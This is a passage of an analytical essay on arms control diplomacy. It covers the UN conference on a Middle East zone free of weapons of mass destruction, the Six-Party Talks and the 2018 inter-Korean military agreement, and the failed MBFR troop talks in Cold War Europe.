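In 2010 the members planned a conference that every state in the region would attend. Under the 2018 decision, the Secretary-General only has to invite them, so no government can prevent a session by refusing to attend. Because the states of the region still make every decision by consensus, Israel could block any text if it attended.

This approach suited the Arab states because they no longer needed American consent or had to wait for the next NPT review, and the sponsors could not postpone the meeting again. They can also keep pressing the sponsors over the 1995 resolution, since the participants repeat at each opportunity that the conference does not replace it. The drawback was that they had started the process by outvoting the state whose agreement they most needed.

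### Why Israel and the United States stay away

Israel has long argued that the states of the region should negotiate a zone directly, after they have recognised one another and made peace. On this view, the General Assembly reversed the order by calling a conference first, in a vote that Israel was sure to lose. Israeli officials also say the process singles out their country, even though Iraq, Libya, Syria and Iran all breached nuclear commitments they had accepted as NPT members. A further reason for Israel's opposition, which its officials have less cause to stress, is that it neither confirms nor denies having nuclear weapons and so has little to gain from an annual meeting about them.

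The American argument follows from the first of these. Washington has said that it will not take part in a conference that the states of the region have not all agreed to hold, and that the region is not ready for a zone. Britain also disliked the 2018 decision, but it attended the first session and has kept attending. Its delegate expressed regret at that session that the conference was taking place, which drew angry replies from Syria and Iran. France also attended, and warned the others against isolating any one state.

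Dolev, Kiyaei and Saadallah think Israel is wrong to stay away, because the consensus rule means it would have nothing to lose by joining. That addresses the fear of being outvoted, but not the objection that merely attending would concede that the zone can come before peace, or the worry that each session would begin with questions about Dimona.

### Seven sessions

| Session | President | What happened |
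|---|---|---|
| First, November 2019 | Jordan | 23 states of the region attended and declared their intent to pursue a binding treaty |
| Second, late 2021 | Kuwait | First detailed debate on a treaty's contents; delegates set up a working committee to meet between sessions |
| Third, November 2022 | Lebanon | Delegates continued the treaty debate |
| Fourth, November 2023 | Libya | Delegates adopted a decision under which later presidents took office |
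| Fifth, November 2024 | Mauritania | 20 members attended and discussed verification and peaceful nuclear energy |
| Sixth, November 2025 | Morocco | 22 members attended and discussed security guarantees and the handling of disputes |
| Seventh, November 2026 | Oman | Scheduled for 16 to 20 November, after a year of preparatory meetings |

The pandemic prevented a session in 2020. The conference has 24 members from the region, and UNIDIR's *Sixth Session of the Conference* lists Israel and Comoros as the two that missed the 2025 meeting. China, France, Russia and Britain came as observers. The United States is the only invited observer that has never attended.

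The delegates have done substantive work on what a treaty might contain. In 2021 they discussed banning the development, possession and transit of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. For verification they looked mainly to existing inspection bodies, such as the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and some suggested adding a regional inspection system. One delegation said the treaty should not depend on the Middle East peace process, whereas Israel holds that peace has to come first.

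By 2025 the discussion had become more technical. The United Nations' *Report of the Conference on the Establishment of a Middle East Zone* (2025) describes a possible procedure for suspected breaches. A state with a concern would first ask for clarification and consult the other side, perhaps through a body created by the treaty. A fact-finding mission might follow. Some delegations wanted to keep the International Court of Justice as a last resort. The members also want the nuclear powers to promise, in a binding protocol, never to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against any state in the zone.

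Members still disagree on some issues even though Israel is absent. Some support fact-finding missions, while others say the proposal needs more study. Some regard the IAEA's additional protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors wider access, as critical, but many insist that joining it must remain voluntary. A treaty's success would depend on how these questions are settled, but the delegates can leave them open because they have agreed that nothing they say prejudges their governments' later positions. Like the ACRS rule that nothing was agreed until everything was, this makes it easy to talk but postpones the difficult commitments.

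### War with Iran

Israel attacked Iran in June 2025, and the United States joined by bombing Iranian nuclear sites. Five months later, Iran attended the conference's sixth session. In the session's report, the members recalled a statement by the non-aligned countries condemning the Israeli attacks, in part because they struck facilities under IAEA inspection. The members also condemned Israel's wars in Gaza and Lebanon. Amid these several paragraphs of condemnation, they called Israel's absence a key challenge and asked future presidents to seek the Secretary-General's help in getting Israel and the United States to attend.

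Israel and the United States fought Iran again in 2026, but preparations for the conference continued. Oman held an event on the zone in April, during the NPT review conference covered in the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). The working committee met again in September and, according to the Omani Foreign Ministry's *Oman chairs meeting for Conference* (2026), discussed the institutions a treaty would need and how it would fit with existing agreements. That month IAEA members adopted an Egyptian resolution calling for inspections at all nuclear facilities in the Middle East, as Xinhua's *IAEA adopts Egypt-proposed resolution on monitoring nuclear facilities in Middle East* (2026) reported. Egypt said the November session would be a chance for serious dialogue.

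UNIDIR runs a research project on the zone, with Arab, Iranian and Israeli staff, and it can bring together people whose governments will not meet. Divsallar (2026), in *Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Trends in the Middle East*, reports that the wars since October 2023 made this much harder. Participants worried about their safety and reputations and hesitated to discuss sensitive subjects with adversaries. New visa restrictions also made meetings harder to hold, and the project moved several events out of the region or online. Some governments whose support the zone would need became more interested in restoring deterrence. Divsallar writes from inside the project, so the account is better evidence of who would come to a workshop than of what cabinets decided. Even so, it suggests that the wars hurt the contacts that included Israelis more than the conference, which did not include them.

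The seventh session was under way in New York on 17 November 2026, according to Oman Observer's *Oman chairs conference on ME zone free of WMD* (2026). The same day, the Emirati newspaper Al-Ittihad (2026) reported that the United Arab Emirates had renewed its commitment to a treaty that would take account of the region's legitimate security concerns. The session's results are not yet clear.

### Meeting without the state that matters most

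The conference has survived wars that would probably have broken up any meeting that included both Israelis and Iranians. It has lasted partly because Israel does not attend, so its survival is weak evidence of success. The conference is a borderline case by the standard of collapse set out earlier, because its members can agree on reports and draft ideas but can decide nothing about the region's only nuclear arsenal.

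There is still a good case for holding the conference. Iran, Iraq, Libya and Syria, whose absence weakened ACRS, all take part. Their officials spend a week each year with Saudi, Egyptian and Emirati counterparts on subjects most had rarely discussed together. They are building expertise and a record of agreed points, which some members want to keep to help interpret a future treaty. The conference may also have eased some of the pressure on the NPT. The treaty's 2022 review also failed, but because Russia blocked the final document over language on a Ukrainian nuclear plant, not because of the zone.

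Latin America offers some encouragement. Its governments signed a treaty creating a nuclear-weapon-free zone in 1967 and allowed willing states to bring it into force for themselves. Argentina and Brazil became full parties only in 1994, after their own politics had changed. Africa is less encouraging, because its governments called for a zone in 1964 but did not conclude a treaty until South Africa had dismantled its bombs. A zone, or talks about one, did not persuade a holdout by itself in either region.

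Meeting without Israel also has drawbacks. The longer the other states spend drafting, the more likely it is that Israel, if it ever came, would have to accept or reopen texts that its rivals had already settled. Dolev, Kiyaei and Saadallah saw the danger at the first session, where most speakers talked about Israel in its absence. They warned that if the aim is to disarm Israel, then Israel holds all the power whether it attends or not. Governments that issue declarations on military AI without the United States or China run a similar risk.

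An Army Technology article on a study for SIPRI, a Swedish peace research institute, describes two alternatives, concluding the treaty without Israel or making the zone part of a wider dialogue on regional security. The second is close to what Israel wanted at Glion, and Arab governments have reason to fear that the nuclear issue would again be put off to a later stage that never comes.

The first alternative would depend on the treaty's entry-into-force clause, which diplomats usually leave until late. *Prospects for a Nuclear-Weapon-Free Zone in the Middle East* (2026), which compares the proposal with the Latin American and African treaties, lists entry into force among the main obstacles, along with the zone's scope, verification and enforcement. If the treaty takes effect only when Israel ratifies it, Israel can delay it indefinitely. If it takes effect without Israel, the other members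 gain little on nuclear weapons, since they have all already renounced them under the NPT, but they take on new duties. Egypt, for instance, has never joined the Chemical Weapons Convention, citing Israel's position on the NPT as its reason. It would have to give up that bargaining position without getting anything from Israel in return.

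## Korea: the Six-Party Talks and the 2018 military agreement

The Six-Party Talks included every important government. Between August 2003 and December 2008, North Korea, South Korea, the United States, China, Japan and Russia met in Beijing, with China in the chair, to negotiate an end to North Korea's nuclear weapons programme. They agreed on a joint statement in 2005 and two detailed follow-up deals in 2007, and North Korea completed most of the work of disabling its plutonium plants. The talks still collapsed after disputes over who should act first and what inspectors could take away with them. In 2018 the two Koreas made a narrower agreement on how their armies would behave near the border, which lasted about five years.

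The most detailed published figures on the talks come from the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress. North Korea published its positions but almost nothing about how it reached them, so outsiders can only guess at its motives.

### The bargain of 1994

The distrust went back to the Agreed Framework of 1994. North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium programme at Yongbyon, a nuclear complex north of Pyongyang. In return, an American-led consortium was to build two light-water reactors by 2003 and supply 500,000 tons of heavy fuel oil a year in the meantime (Manyin and Nikitin, *Foreign Assistance to North Korea*, 2010). Light-water reactors generate electricity but are harder to use for making bomb material than the graphite reactors they were meant to replace.

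In October 2002 American officials reported that North Korea had admitted to a secret programme for enriching uranium, another way to make material for a bomb. The consortium stopped delivering oil and never finished the reactors. North Korea denied having such a programme, expelled the inspectors, restarted Yongbyon and left the NPT. When the six governments met, the United States believed it had paid for a freeze that North Korea was evading, while North Korea had kept its reactor shut for eight years and received no replacement.

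### "Action for action"

The first three rounds produced little, and North Korea then stayed away for about a year. The fourth round ended on 19 September 2005 with the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Joint Statement of the Fourth Round of the Six-Party Talks* (2005), which still defines what a Korean nuclear bargain would contain. North Korea committed to abandoning all its nuclear weapons and existing nuclear programmes and to rejoining the NPT "at an early date". The United States affirmed that it had no intention of attacking it. The other five governments offered energy aid, and the United States and Japan each agreed to work towards normal relations with Pyongyang.

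The six agreed to do all this in phases, on the principle of "commitment for commitment, action for action". One side takes a step, the other answers with its own, and if no answer comes, the first side stops, so neither has to disarm or pay in full before the other has done anything. This was a sensible response to a sequencing dispute, but in September 2005 the governments still had to agree on which actions matched which.

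The six parties disagreed at once over the light-water reactors that North Korea still wanted. They had agreed to discuss them "at an appropriate time". *Light Water Reactors at the Six Party Talks* (Hayes, von Hippel and colleagues, 2005) recounts that the American negotiator, Christopher Hill, accepted those words only after China had persuaded North Korea to agree to give up "all" its weapons. By then the delegates were already packing to go home. China had reportedly warned the Americans that it would blame them publicly if they stayed inflexible about the reactors.

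Hill read out the American interpretation at the closing session. The appropriate time to discuss the reactors would come only when North Korea had eliminated its nuclear weapons and programmes, international inspectors had verified this to everyone's satisfaction, and the country had shown a lasting commitment to transparency. North Korea's foreign ministry replied the next day in a statement that the Acronym Institute's *Spokesman for DPRK Foreign Ministry on Six-Party Talks* (2005) reproduces. The ministry said the United States "should not even dream" of North Korea dismantling its deterrent before it received the reactors, which it called a physical guarantee for building confidence. North Korea, like Israel in its dispute with Egypt, had nuclear weapons and wanted confidence-building to come first.

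Taken literally, the North Korean sequence was unworkable, since the reactors would take at least five years to build. But the American sequence would have required North Korea to give up its only leverage in exchange for talks. Hayes and colleagues proposed that the parties start discussing the reactors after the weapons were dismantled, which might take three months to a year, and supply them after certifying that nothing was hidden, which might take another one to three years. They thought Russian reactors might also avoid American legal obstacles. This was a reasonable compromise on timing, but Hayes and colleagues believed North Korea mainly wanted a new security relationship with the United States, which no reactor schedule could provide.

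North Korea also claimed that every other party supported its position on discussing the reactors. But within two days, Russia's foreign minister had said the reactors could be discussed only after dismantlement, according to the Nautilus Institute's *NAPSNet Daily Report Wednesday, September 21, 2005* (2005). Japan had already rejected the sequence North Korea wanted.

### The frozen money

Four days before the joint statement, the US Treasury named Banco Delta Asia, a small bank in Macau, as a suspected channel for North Korean counterfeit money and other illicit earnings. Customers rushed to withdraw their deposits, and the Macau authorities froze about $25 million in North Korean accounts. American officials described the Treasury's action as law enforcement, separate from the nuclear talks. Hill had reserved the right to take such action in the same closing statement. North Korea took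 the action as proof that Washington had never meant to keep the bargain, and after a short session in November 2005 it refused to return to the talks until it had the money back.

The sum was small. The United States later spent almost six times as much, $146 million, on fuel oil for North Korea, according to Manyin and Nikitin. But the measure hurt far more than the amount suggests, because banks elsewhere also became wary of North Korean customers. During the boycott North Korea tested long-range missiles and then, on 9 October 2006, its first nuclear device. It returned to the talks that December.

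Washington agreed in early 2007 that Macau could release the funds, but no commercial bank wanted to handle them. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York and a Russian bank transferred the money in June. North Korea shut down Yongbyon in July, three months after the agreed deadline. Whether the Treasury's action was wise depends on how much one thinks pressure contributed to North Korea's return. Either way, it tied the nuclear talks to a financial dispute that the negotiators did not control and that took months to resolve.

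### Fuel oil for disabled plants

The shutdown was North Korea's part of a deal reached on 13 February 2007, the text of which is in the Nautilus Institute's *Initial Actions for the Implementation of the Joint Statement* (2007). North Korea was to shut and seal Yongbyon and readmit inspectors within 60 days, in return for 50,000 tons of heavy fuel oil. In the next phase it would declare all its nuclear programmes and disable its plants, and the other parties would raise total aid to the equivalent of one million tons of oil. The deal also set up five working groups on denuclearisation, North Korea's relations with the United States, its relations with Japan, energy aid and regional security. In principle, progress in one group was not to affect the others, which was close to the opposite of the ACRS rule that nothing was agreed until everything was.

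A second deal followed in October. Under the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Second-Phase Actions for the Implementation of the Joint Statement* (2007), North Korea would disable three plants at Yongbyon by 31 December, namely the reactor, the plant that made its fuel, and the reprocessing plant that extracted plutonium from the used fuel. It would also hand over a "complete and correct" declaration by the same date. In parallel with North Korea's actions, the United States would move towards taking it off the US list of state sponsors of terrorism.

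Disabling a plant means removing or damaging enough equipment that restarting it takes time. It falls short of dismantling, and North Korea could reverse it. American technicians were on site for the work, and the US State Department paid North Korea's labour costs. The work was about 80% complete by early 2009, according to *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons Development and Diplomacy* (Niksch, 2010).

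### What small steps can and cannot do

Suppose Aren, an invented state, agrees to scrap its missiles, and Borva, another, agrees to lift an embargo and sign a peace treaty. Each side gains 10 from the other's concession and loses 5 by making its own. If each makes its whole concession in one step, the side that goes first loses 5 and may get nothing back.

Now suppose the two sides split the bargain into five rounds. In each round, each side hands over a concession worth 2 to the other side and 1 to itself, so a completed round leaves both better off by 1. The side that goes first now risks only one concession worth 2 at a time. Cheating early makes little sense, because if Borva gives nothing in return in the first round, it saves 1 but loses the gain of 1 from each of the four later rounds.

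The protection weakens towards the end. In the fourth round Borva would save 1 by cheating and lose 1, and in the fifth it would save 1 and lose nothing. If Aren expects Borva to cheat in the fifth round, it has no reason to begin that round. The fourth round then becomes the last, and the same reasoning applies to it. Something valuable therefore has to continue after the final step, such as trade that both sides would hate to lose.

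A worse problem arises when the last step is irreversible. In the first four rounds Aren might park its missiles, drain their fuel and admit inspectors, all of which it could undo in weeks. In the fifth it melts the missiles down. Borva can still reimpose the embargo and tear up the treaty at any time. So Aren risks the whole 10 when it takes the last step, because it has nothing left to take back if Borva reverses everything. Dividing that step into smaller ones helps a little, but at some point Aren no longer has enough missiles to deter anyone.

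In Korea, each side risked making concessions it could not recover if the other backed out. The donors could not take back fuel oil once North Korea had burned it. By March 2009 North Korea had received 500,000 tons of fuel oil and equipment equivalent to another 245,110 tons, worth a little over half a billion dollars at the price the United States paid for its own share. *North Korea's Nuclear Weapons Program*, a briefing written for Congress, estimated that the reprocessing plant could restart within months, so the donors bore more of the risk in the early rounds. North Korea would have borne more in a third phase, which the talks never reached, when it was to give up its bombs in return for promises that a later American president could withdraw.

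### Japan's share

The five donors had agreed to provide 200,000 tons each. China, Russia and the United States delivered their full shares, and South Korea delivered 145,110 tons. Japan delivered nothing because it would not contribute until North Korea accounted for the Japanese citizens its agents had abducted in the 1970s and 1980s.

Japan's position was popular at home and hard to fault morally. In the 2005 statement, Japan and North Korea had also tied normal relations to settling "outstanding issues of concern", a phrase that covered the abductions. But the fuel was payment for nuclear steps, and Japan's refusal left a fifth of it without a donor. Manyin and Nikitin report that Washington looked for substitutes, and that Australia and New Zealand reportedly offered $10 million each, enough for about 30,000 tons, though the wording leaves it unclear whether that figure was for each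 country or for both together. Japan was considering paying for dismantlement work instead.

North Korea had a fair complaint about the missing oil, but the shortfall probably did not end the talks. Deliveries were irregular mainly because Washington and Pyongyang were arguing about verification and the US terrorism list.

### The quarrel over samples

North Korea submitted its declaration in June 2008, six months late, and blew up its reactor's cooling tower in front of television cameras. It declared that it had produced about 37 kilograms of plutonium. The Arms Control Association's *North Korea Hedges on Nuclear Sampling* compares this with an American estimate of up to 50 kilograms. The difference of up to 13 kilograms was enough for two bombs, at around six kilograms each.

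Inspectors could narrow that gap by analysing samples of reactor graphite and nuclear waste, which preserve traces of how long the reactor ran and how much plutonium came out. Without samples, they would have to rely largely on North Korea's records. In July the six governments agreed that verification would include site visits, documents, interviews with technicians and any other measures all six accepted. The United States then proposed a much stricter protocol and would not take North Korea off the terrorism list until the North accepted it. North Korea refused in August, barred inspectors from the key buildings and began restoring the reprocessing plant.

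Washington partly backed down, announcing on 11 October that North Korea was off the list and that the two sides had an understanding on verification. Some of that understanding was written and some was only spoken. On 13 November North Korea stated that the written part did not include sampling. The Congressional Research Service's *North Korea’s Nuclear Weapons Development* (2009) likewise describes the October agreement as limited to declared facilities at Yongbyon, without samples, and notes that the Bush administration disputed this. The six parties met in December but could not agree on a text, and they have not met since.

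Both governments had a case. North Korea could argue that it had delivered the declaration it promised in return for delisting, and that the Americans were now adding a condition, since the October 2007 deal contained no rules for checking the declaration. The Americans could reply that a "complete and correct" declaration meant little if nobody could check it, and that the six parties had been working towards "verifiable" denuclearisation since 2005. The negotiators had twice got past an impasse by leaving the disputed point vague, first with "an appropriate time" and then with a spoken promise, and each time the dispute returned within weeks.

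On 5 April 2009 North Korea launched a long-range rocket, which it said carried a satellite. The UN Security Council condemned the launch. On 14 April North Korea withdrew from the Six-Party Talks, announcing that it would "never again take part in such talks", and it expelled the inspectors. It tested a second nuclear device in May.

### Who broke the bargains

In the American account, North Korea took fuel oil under the 1994 agreement while developing uranium enrichment as a second route to the bomb, then denied doing so for seven years. It tested a nuclear weapon a year after promising in the Six-Party Talks to give up all such weapons, refused the sampling that would have exposed a false declaration, and left the talks as soon as it had received most of the oil promised there.

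The North Korean account starts with the reactors that the United States had promised to deliver by 2003. On the day the six parties signed their joint statement, Hill announced that Washington supported closing the consortium. The account also holds that Washington targeted North Korea's bank accounts that same week. It then accuses Washington of withholding the delisting it owed, demanding intrusive inspections that nobody had agreed to, and taking a satellite launch to the Security Council. North Korea's ministry had argued in 2005 that American conduct caused its withdrawal from the NPT, and that it would not need "even a single nuclear weapon" once the threat was gone.

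The uranium programme, which Pyongyang admitted to in 2009, is strong evidence against North Korea's account. But most of the American actions it complains about did happen. Hayes and colleagues wrote in 2005 that earlier American administrations had shown little hesitation in abandoning commitments to North Korea, so its fear of being cheated at the last step had some basis.

Besides the sampling dispute, Niksch points to two other causes of the collapse, the stroke that North Korea's leader, Kim Jong-il, suffered in August 2008 and the tougher demands that North Korea made from January 2009. It now wanted diplomatic relations before any final nuclear agreement, and large cuts in American forces in and around Korea as part of one. These demands suggest that it may have decided by then to keep its weapons, in which case a better protocol would have delayed the collapse by a few months at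 most. The steps taken in 2007 and 2008 are evidence that it had not always intended to keep them, or at least that it was willing to trade away part of the programme. The talks were in trouble before the stroke, though. North Korea had been resisting the American terms since July, and it refused the protocol in August.

### The military agreement of 2018

By 2018 North Korea had tested six nuclear devices and a missile that could probably reach the United States. That year its leader, Kim Jong-un, turned to summits, meeting South Korea's president, Moon Jae-in, in April and May, and President Donald Trump in June. On 19 September, during Kim's third summit with Moon, in Pyongyang, the two Koreas' defence ministers signed an agreement on their forces along the border. It contained confidence-building measures and some limits on military activity, but did not reduce either side's forces. The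 Korean War had ended in 1953 with an armistice but no peace treaty, and a demilitarised zone four kilometres wide still separates the two sides, with a demarcation line down the middle.

| Subject | What the two sides agreed | How it fared |
|---|---|---|
| Land | No artillery firing or exercises by regiments or larger units within 5 km of the line | South Korea resumed front-line firing in mid-2024 |
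| Sea | No live firing in buffer zones off both coasts; covers on coastal guns | North Korean shells fell in the zones in late 2022 |
| Air | No military aircraft within 20 km of the line in the west or 40 km in the east, with narrower bands for helicopters and drones | North Korean drones crossed in December 2022; Seoul suspended the clause in November 2023 |
| Guard posts | Each side to withdraw eleven posts that stood close to the other's | Each demolished ten and emptied one; North Korean troops returned in November 2023 |
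| Joint Security Area | No firearms at the post where the two sides meet | Both disarmed; North Korean guards carried pistols again by late 2023 |

In December 2018, soldiers from North and South Korea crossed the military demarcation line to inspect each other's demolished guard posts, the first inspections of this kind. South Korean officials later questioned whether the North had left underground rooms intact, so the inspections did not settle whether the posts had been fully destroyed.

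Politics tied the military agreement to the nuclear talks, though its text did not. Kim and Moon issued it with a declaration in which Kim offered to dismantle Yongbyon permanently if the United States took "corresponding measures", and Moon wanted calm on the border to help Trump and Kim reach a deal. When Trump and Kim met in Hanoi in February 2019, Kim offered to dismantle Yongbyon in return for relief from most of the main sanctions, but Trump wanted more than Yongbyon, and they parted without an agreement. The military agreement's firing limits stayed in force, but North Korea lost interest in its unfinished parts. The joint military committee that was to work out further steps never met, and South Korean soldiers searched alone for the war dead whom both sides had agreed to look for together.

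### Whether it reduced incidents

Supporters of the agreement point out that from its signing until the autumn of 2022, there were very few shots or clashes along a border that had seen many. Even after North Korea blew up the liaison office it shared with the South in June 2020 and threatened to send its soldiers back to the guard posts, Kim put the deployment on hold.

Critics answer that North Korea broke the rules whenever it wanted to. It fired coastal guns in a buffer zone in 2019 and hit a South Korean guard post with machine-gun fire in 2020. South Korea's defence ministry counted seventeen clear violations by the end of 2022, fifteen of them that year. The military later gave a total in the thousands, mostly times when North Korean crews had opened the covers of coastal guns. Both counts can be correct, but they lead to very different conclusions about whether the agreement worked.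 Critics also argued that the no-fly zones hurt South Korea more than the North, since South Korea depended on aircraft and drones to watch the artillery aimed at Seoul.

The timing makes it hard to credit the agreement with much of the calm. Tension had already fallen in early 2018, months before anyone signed. Shelling resumed in 2022 while the agreement was still in force, after relations had soured and the South had elected a more hawkish president, Yoon Suk-yeol. This is what one would expect if politics caused both the agreement and the calm. The period from the failed Hanoi summit to 2022 fits this explanation less well, because the border stayed mostly calm despite bad relations. That suggests the rules did some good, although North Korea's isolation during the pandemic may also explain the calm.

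### Suspension and abandonment

In January 2023, after the North Korean drone flights, Yoon told officials to consider suspending the agreement if the North intruded again. When North Korea put a spy satellite into orbit that November, South Korea suspended the no-fly clause so that it could resume surveillance flights. The next day North Korea declared it was no longer bound by any of the agreement. Within days its soldiers were back at the old guard posts with what looked like recoilless rifles, according to Asia Economy's *First Military Action Since the Declaration of Termination*. In June 2024, after North Korea floated hundreds of balloons carrying rubbish across the border, South Korea suspended the rest of the agreement and held its first front-line firing drills within weeks. ABC News' *Sister of North Korean leader Kim calls South Korea's live-fire drills* reports that Kim Yo-jong,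 Kim Jong Un's sister and spokeswoman, called them "suicidal hysteria".

South Koreans still disagree about who ended the 2018 military agreement. Asia Economy's *PPP Slams Plan to Restore September 19 Deal* reports that Yoon's People Power Party believes North Korean provocations had already destroyed it. Pyongyang blames the South's suspension and its exercises with the United States. North Korea had clearly violated the agreement first, but South Korea was the first to formally suspend part of it, in response to a satellite launch that the agreement did not cover. The launch broke UN resolutions, so Seoul had reason to respond, but suspending some of the border rules made it easy for North Korea to abandon the whole agreement.

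### Seoul's attempt to restore it

Lee Jae-myung, elected president in June 2025 after the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office, wanted to restore the agreement. In September his unification minister, Chung Dong-young, said the government aimed to do so within the year, but it did not. Meanwhile, North Korean soldiers had been laying mines and building fences and roads inside the demilitarised zone, and they sometimes strayed over the military demarcation line. The Lokmat Times' *North Korean troops crossed inter-Korean land border 10 times in November* (2025) cites South Korean military figures of sixteen crossings since March, ten of them in November. Seoul proposed military talks on where the line ran, because many of its 1953 markers had disappeared.

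Lee got an opening in January 2026, when North Korea announced that it had intercepted drones from the South. He denied that his government had sent them and ordered an investigation. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Pyongyang's Mixed Messages to Lee* describes the North's reaction as unusually restrained. In February Chung expressed regret to the North and said that Seoul would restore parts of the agreement on its own, beginning with the no-fly zones, according to *Seoul seeks to revive inter-Korean no-fly zone* (Ji 2026).

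The United States did not agree. The zones affect areas under the United Nations Command, the American-led body that oversees the armistice, which is headed by the same general who commands US forces in Korea. A week after the announcement, Financial News' *Chung Dong-young on USFK's lack of consent for restoring no-fly zone* (2026) reported that the government had failed to win American cooperation and was handing the matter to its National Security Office. The United States had not signed the 2018 agreement, but it accepted the zones at the time, while it was negotiating with Kim. By 2026, Seoul needed the consent of a country outside the agreement even to restrict its own aircraft.

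North Korea showed little interest in restoring the agreement. Kim Jong-un had redefined the South as a hostile state and no longer spoke of reunification, and from March 2026 his soldiers stepped up fortification near the border, including walls. In May he gathered his division and brigade commanders and called for a stronger "southern border", according to Daily Maverick (2026). The South Korean outlet Edaily (2026) noted that Lee left the military agreement out of his speech on 15 August and proposed talks on formally ending the Korean War. That would be a political settlement, which is much more to ask for than a rule about drones.

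On 21 September 2026 a mine explosion in the demilitarised zone injured three South Korean soldiers. Seoul blamed North Korean mines, the United Nations Command called it a violation of the armistice, and Kim Yo-jong denied responsibility. Ten days later Lee told his armed forces that he would keep seeking practical ways to lower tension (Yi 2026, *President keeps NK dialogue push amid DMZ mine dispute*). His government still decided to keep calling the North Korean regime and military enemies in its first defence white paper (Hwang 2026, *Why Lee is keeping North Korea’s ‘enemy’ label despite his peace push*).

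Washington has done no better with the nuclear question. The Institute for the Study of War judges in *Korean Peninsula Update, September 2, 2026* (2026) that North Korea will not trade its weapons for smaller military exercises and temporary sanctions relief, though it might accept a meeting between leaders of nuclear states on avoiding escalation. South Korean experts quoted in Jung's *N. Korea seeks to cement permanent border as Seoul vows firm response* (2026) think Pyongyang wants to make the division of the peninsula permanent. A government with that aim could still benefit from rules about shooting across the border, which would not require it to trust the South or give up any warheads, but so far North Korea has chosen walls and mines instead.

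## Conventional forces in Europe, from the 1973 talks to the 2023 withdrawal

For most of the Cold War, the American-led NATO alliance faced the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet Union's alliance with the communist governments of Eastern Europe, across the border between the two German states. From 1973 to 1989 the two alliances tried and failed to agree on cutting their troops in Central Europe. In 1986 they agreed on rules for military exercises, and in 1990 they signed the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), which limited tanks, artillery and other non-nuclear weapons and led to the destruction of tens of thousands of them. Russia suspended its part in the treaty in 2007 and left it in 2023.

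### Fifteen years of arguing about troop numbers

The Mutual and Balanced Force Reductions (MBFR) talks began as part of a trade between the United States and the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union wanted a European security conference that would recognise the borders drawn after the Second World War, including the division of Germany. The United States wanted talks on troops. Senator Mike Mansfield was pressing to bring American soldiers home from Europe, and the Nixon administration could argue that it made no sense to withdraw them unilaterally when the Soviet Union might withdraw troops in return. In May 1972 Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev agreed to hold both. Bowman (1985) remarks in *Limiting Conventional Forces in Europe* that each side entered talks it had little enthusiasm for to get the ones it wanted.

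Moscow got what it wanted within two years, when the security conference ended with the Helsinki accords of 1975, but the troop talks continued until 1989. In *Mutual and Balanced Force Reductions*, Freedman treats the troop talks as proof that arms control talks begun for political purposes, without a clear basis for agreement, can stagnate.

The delegates met in Vienna from October 1973 and immediately disagreed about the goal. NATO believed the Warsaw Pact had more troops and wanted each side to come down to about 700,000 ground soldiers. Eastern delegates said the forces were already equal and proposed that each side cut the same percentage, about 17%. If the Pact did have more soldiers, equal percentages would preserve its lead. The Eastern delegates had the word "balanced" struck from the official title because it implied that the Pact would have to cut more.

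In June 1978 the Warsaw Pact accepted NATO's common ceiling in principle. This made little difference, because the two sides could not agree on how many soldiers the Pact had. NATO counted 962,000 Pact ground troops in the zone under discussion, and the Pact declared 805,000. To reach the ceiling, NATO would have had to cut 91,000 soldiers. The Pact would have had to cut 105,000 by its own count, but 262,000 by NATO's.

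Part of the gap came from counting rules. Brady (1981), in *Negotiating European Security*, explains that NATO counted everyone in army uniform, while the Pact counted people doing jobs that armies normally do. Bowman, drawing on a congressional report, attributes about 80,000 of the missing soldiers to Polish troops whom the Pact did not regard as combat forces. About 50,000 more were Soviet soldiers, equivalent to more than four divisions, whom the Pact had not accounted for.

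This became a dispute over what to settle first. NATO wanted figures for each division before anyone withdrew. Eastern delegates answered that equal forces did not need agreed data, and that NATO was using the question to learn how their armies were organised. They also wanted to settle the cuts before discussing how to check them. By 1980 the two sides were close on a first step. NATO proposed withdrawing 13,000 American and 30,000 Soviet soldiers, and the Pact offered to withdraw 20,000 Soviet soldiers in return for the same American cut. But NATO would not discuss the difference until the data was settled, since an agreement based on the wrong starting number would let the Pact conceal soldiers it was supposed to send home.

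Pact leaders later admitted some of what they had denied. *Summary of Discussion among Defense Ministers at the Political Consultative Committee Meeting*, the minutes of a private session in July 1988, records the Soviet defence minister, Dmitrii Yazov, telling colleagues that the Pact had about 30,000 more tanks than NATO. He urged them to publish honest figures because the West already knew the real ones to within about 10,000 men and 1,000 tanks. In January 1989 the Pact declared 59,470 tanks, about 8,000 more than NATO had estimated, according to the Los Angeles Times' *East Bloc Reveals Troop Strength Data*. It still claimed rough equality in manpower, partly by counting navies, so the figures did not settle the old quarrel over soldiers. But if Yazov was right about Western intelligence, a gap of 157,000 men is unlikely to have been a Western miscount.

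The zone also caused trouble. It covered the two German states, Poland, Czechoslovakia, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg. France, which kept troops in West Germany, refused to take part. The Soviet Union was outside the zone, and so was Hungary, although Soviet troops were stationed there. A Soviet unit that went home would be about 600 kilometres from the border between the Germanies, while an American one would be 6,000 kilometres away. NATO at first tried to compensate by asking the Soviet Union to withdraw a tank army of 68,000 men and 1,700 tanks in return for the withdrawal of 29,000 Americans, who would leave their equipment behind. In 1975 it added an offer to withdraw 1,000 nuclear warheads, but the Pact did not respond seriously.

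Eastern delegates mainly wanted to limit the West German army, which supplied nearly half of NATO's troops in the zone, so they asked for a ceiling on each country's forces. NATO refused because, under such ceilings, if one ally brought soldiers home, the others could not replace them. The political scientist Christoph Bluth, working from Eastern archives, confirms that the Warsaw Pact tried to keep its own advantages while constraining the West Germans.

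By the mid-1980s some Western officers no longer wanted the talks to succeed. Bowman, an American air force officer, argued that NATO needed more soldiers and that the Pact's real advantage was in weapons, so an agreement on manpower would leave NATO worse off. The talks ended in early 1989 without any agreed troop cuts.

### Stockholm, 1986

In January 1984, thirty-five states opened separate talks in Stockholm on confidence-building measures. Soviet negotiators had just walked out of two sets of nuclear talks, and Germany was still divided, but the delegates reached agreement in September 1986.

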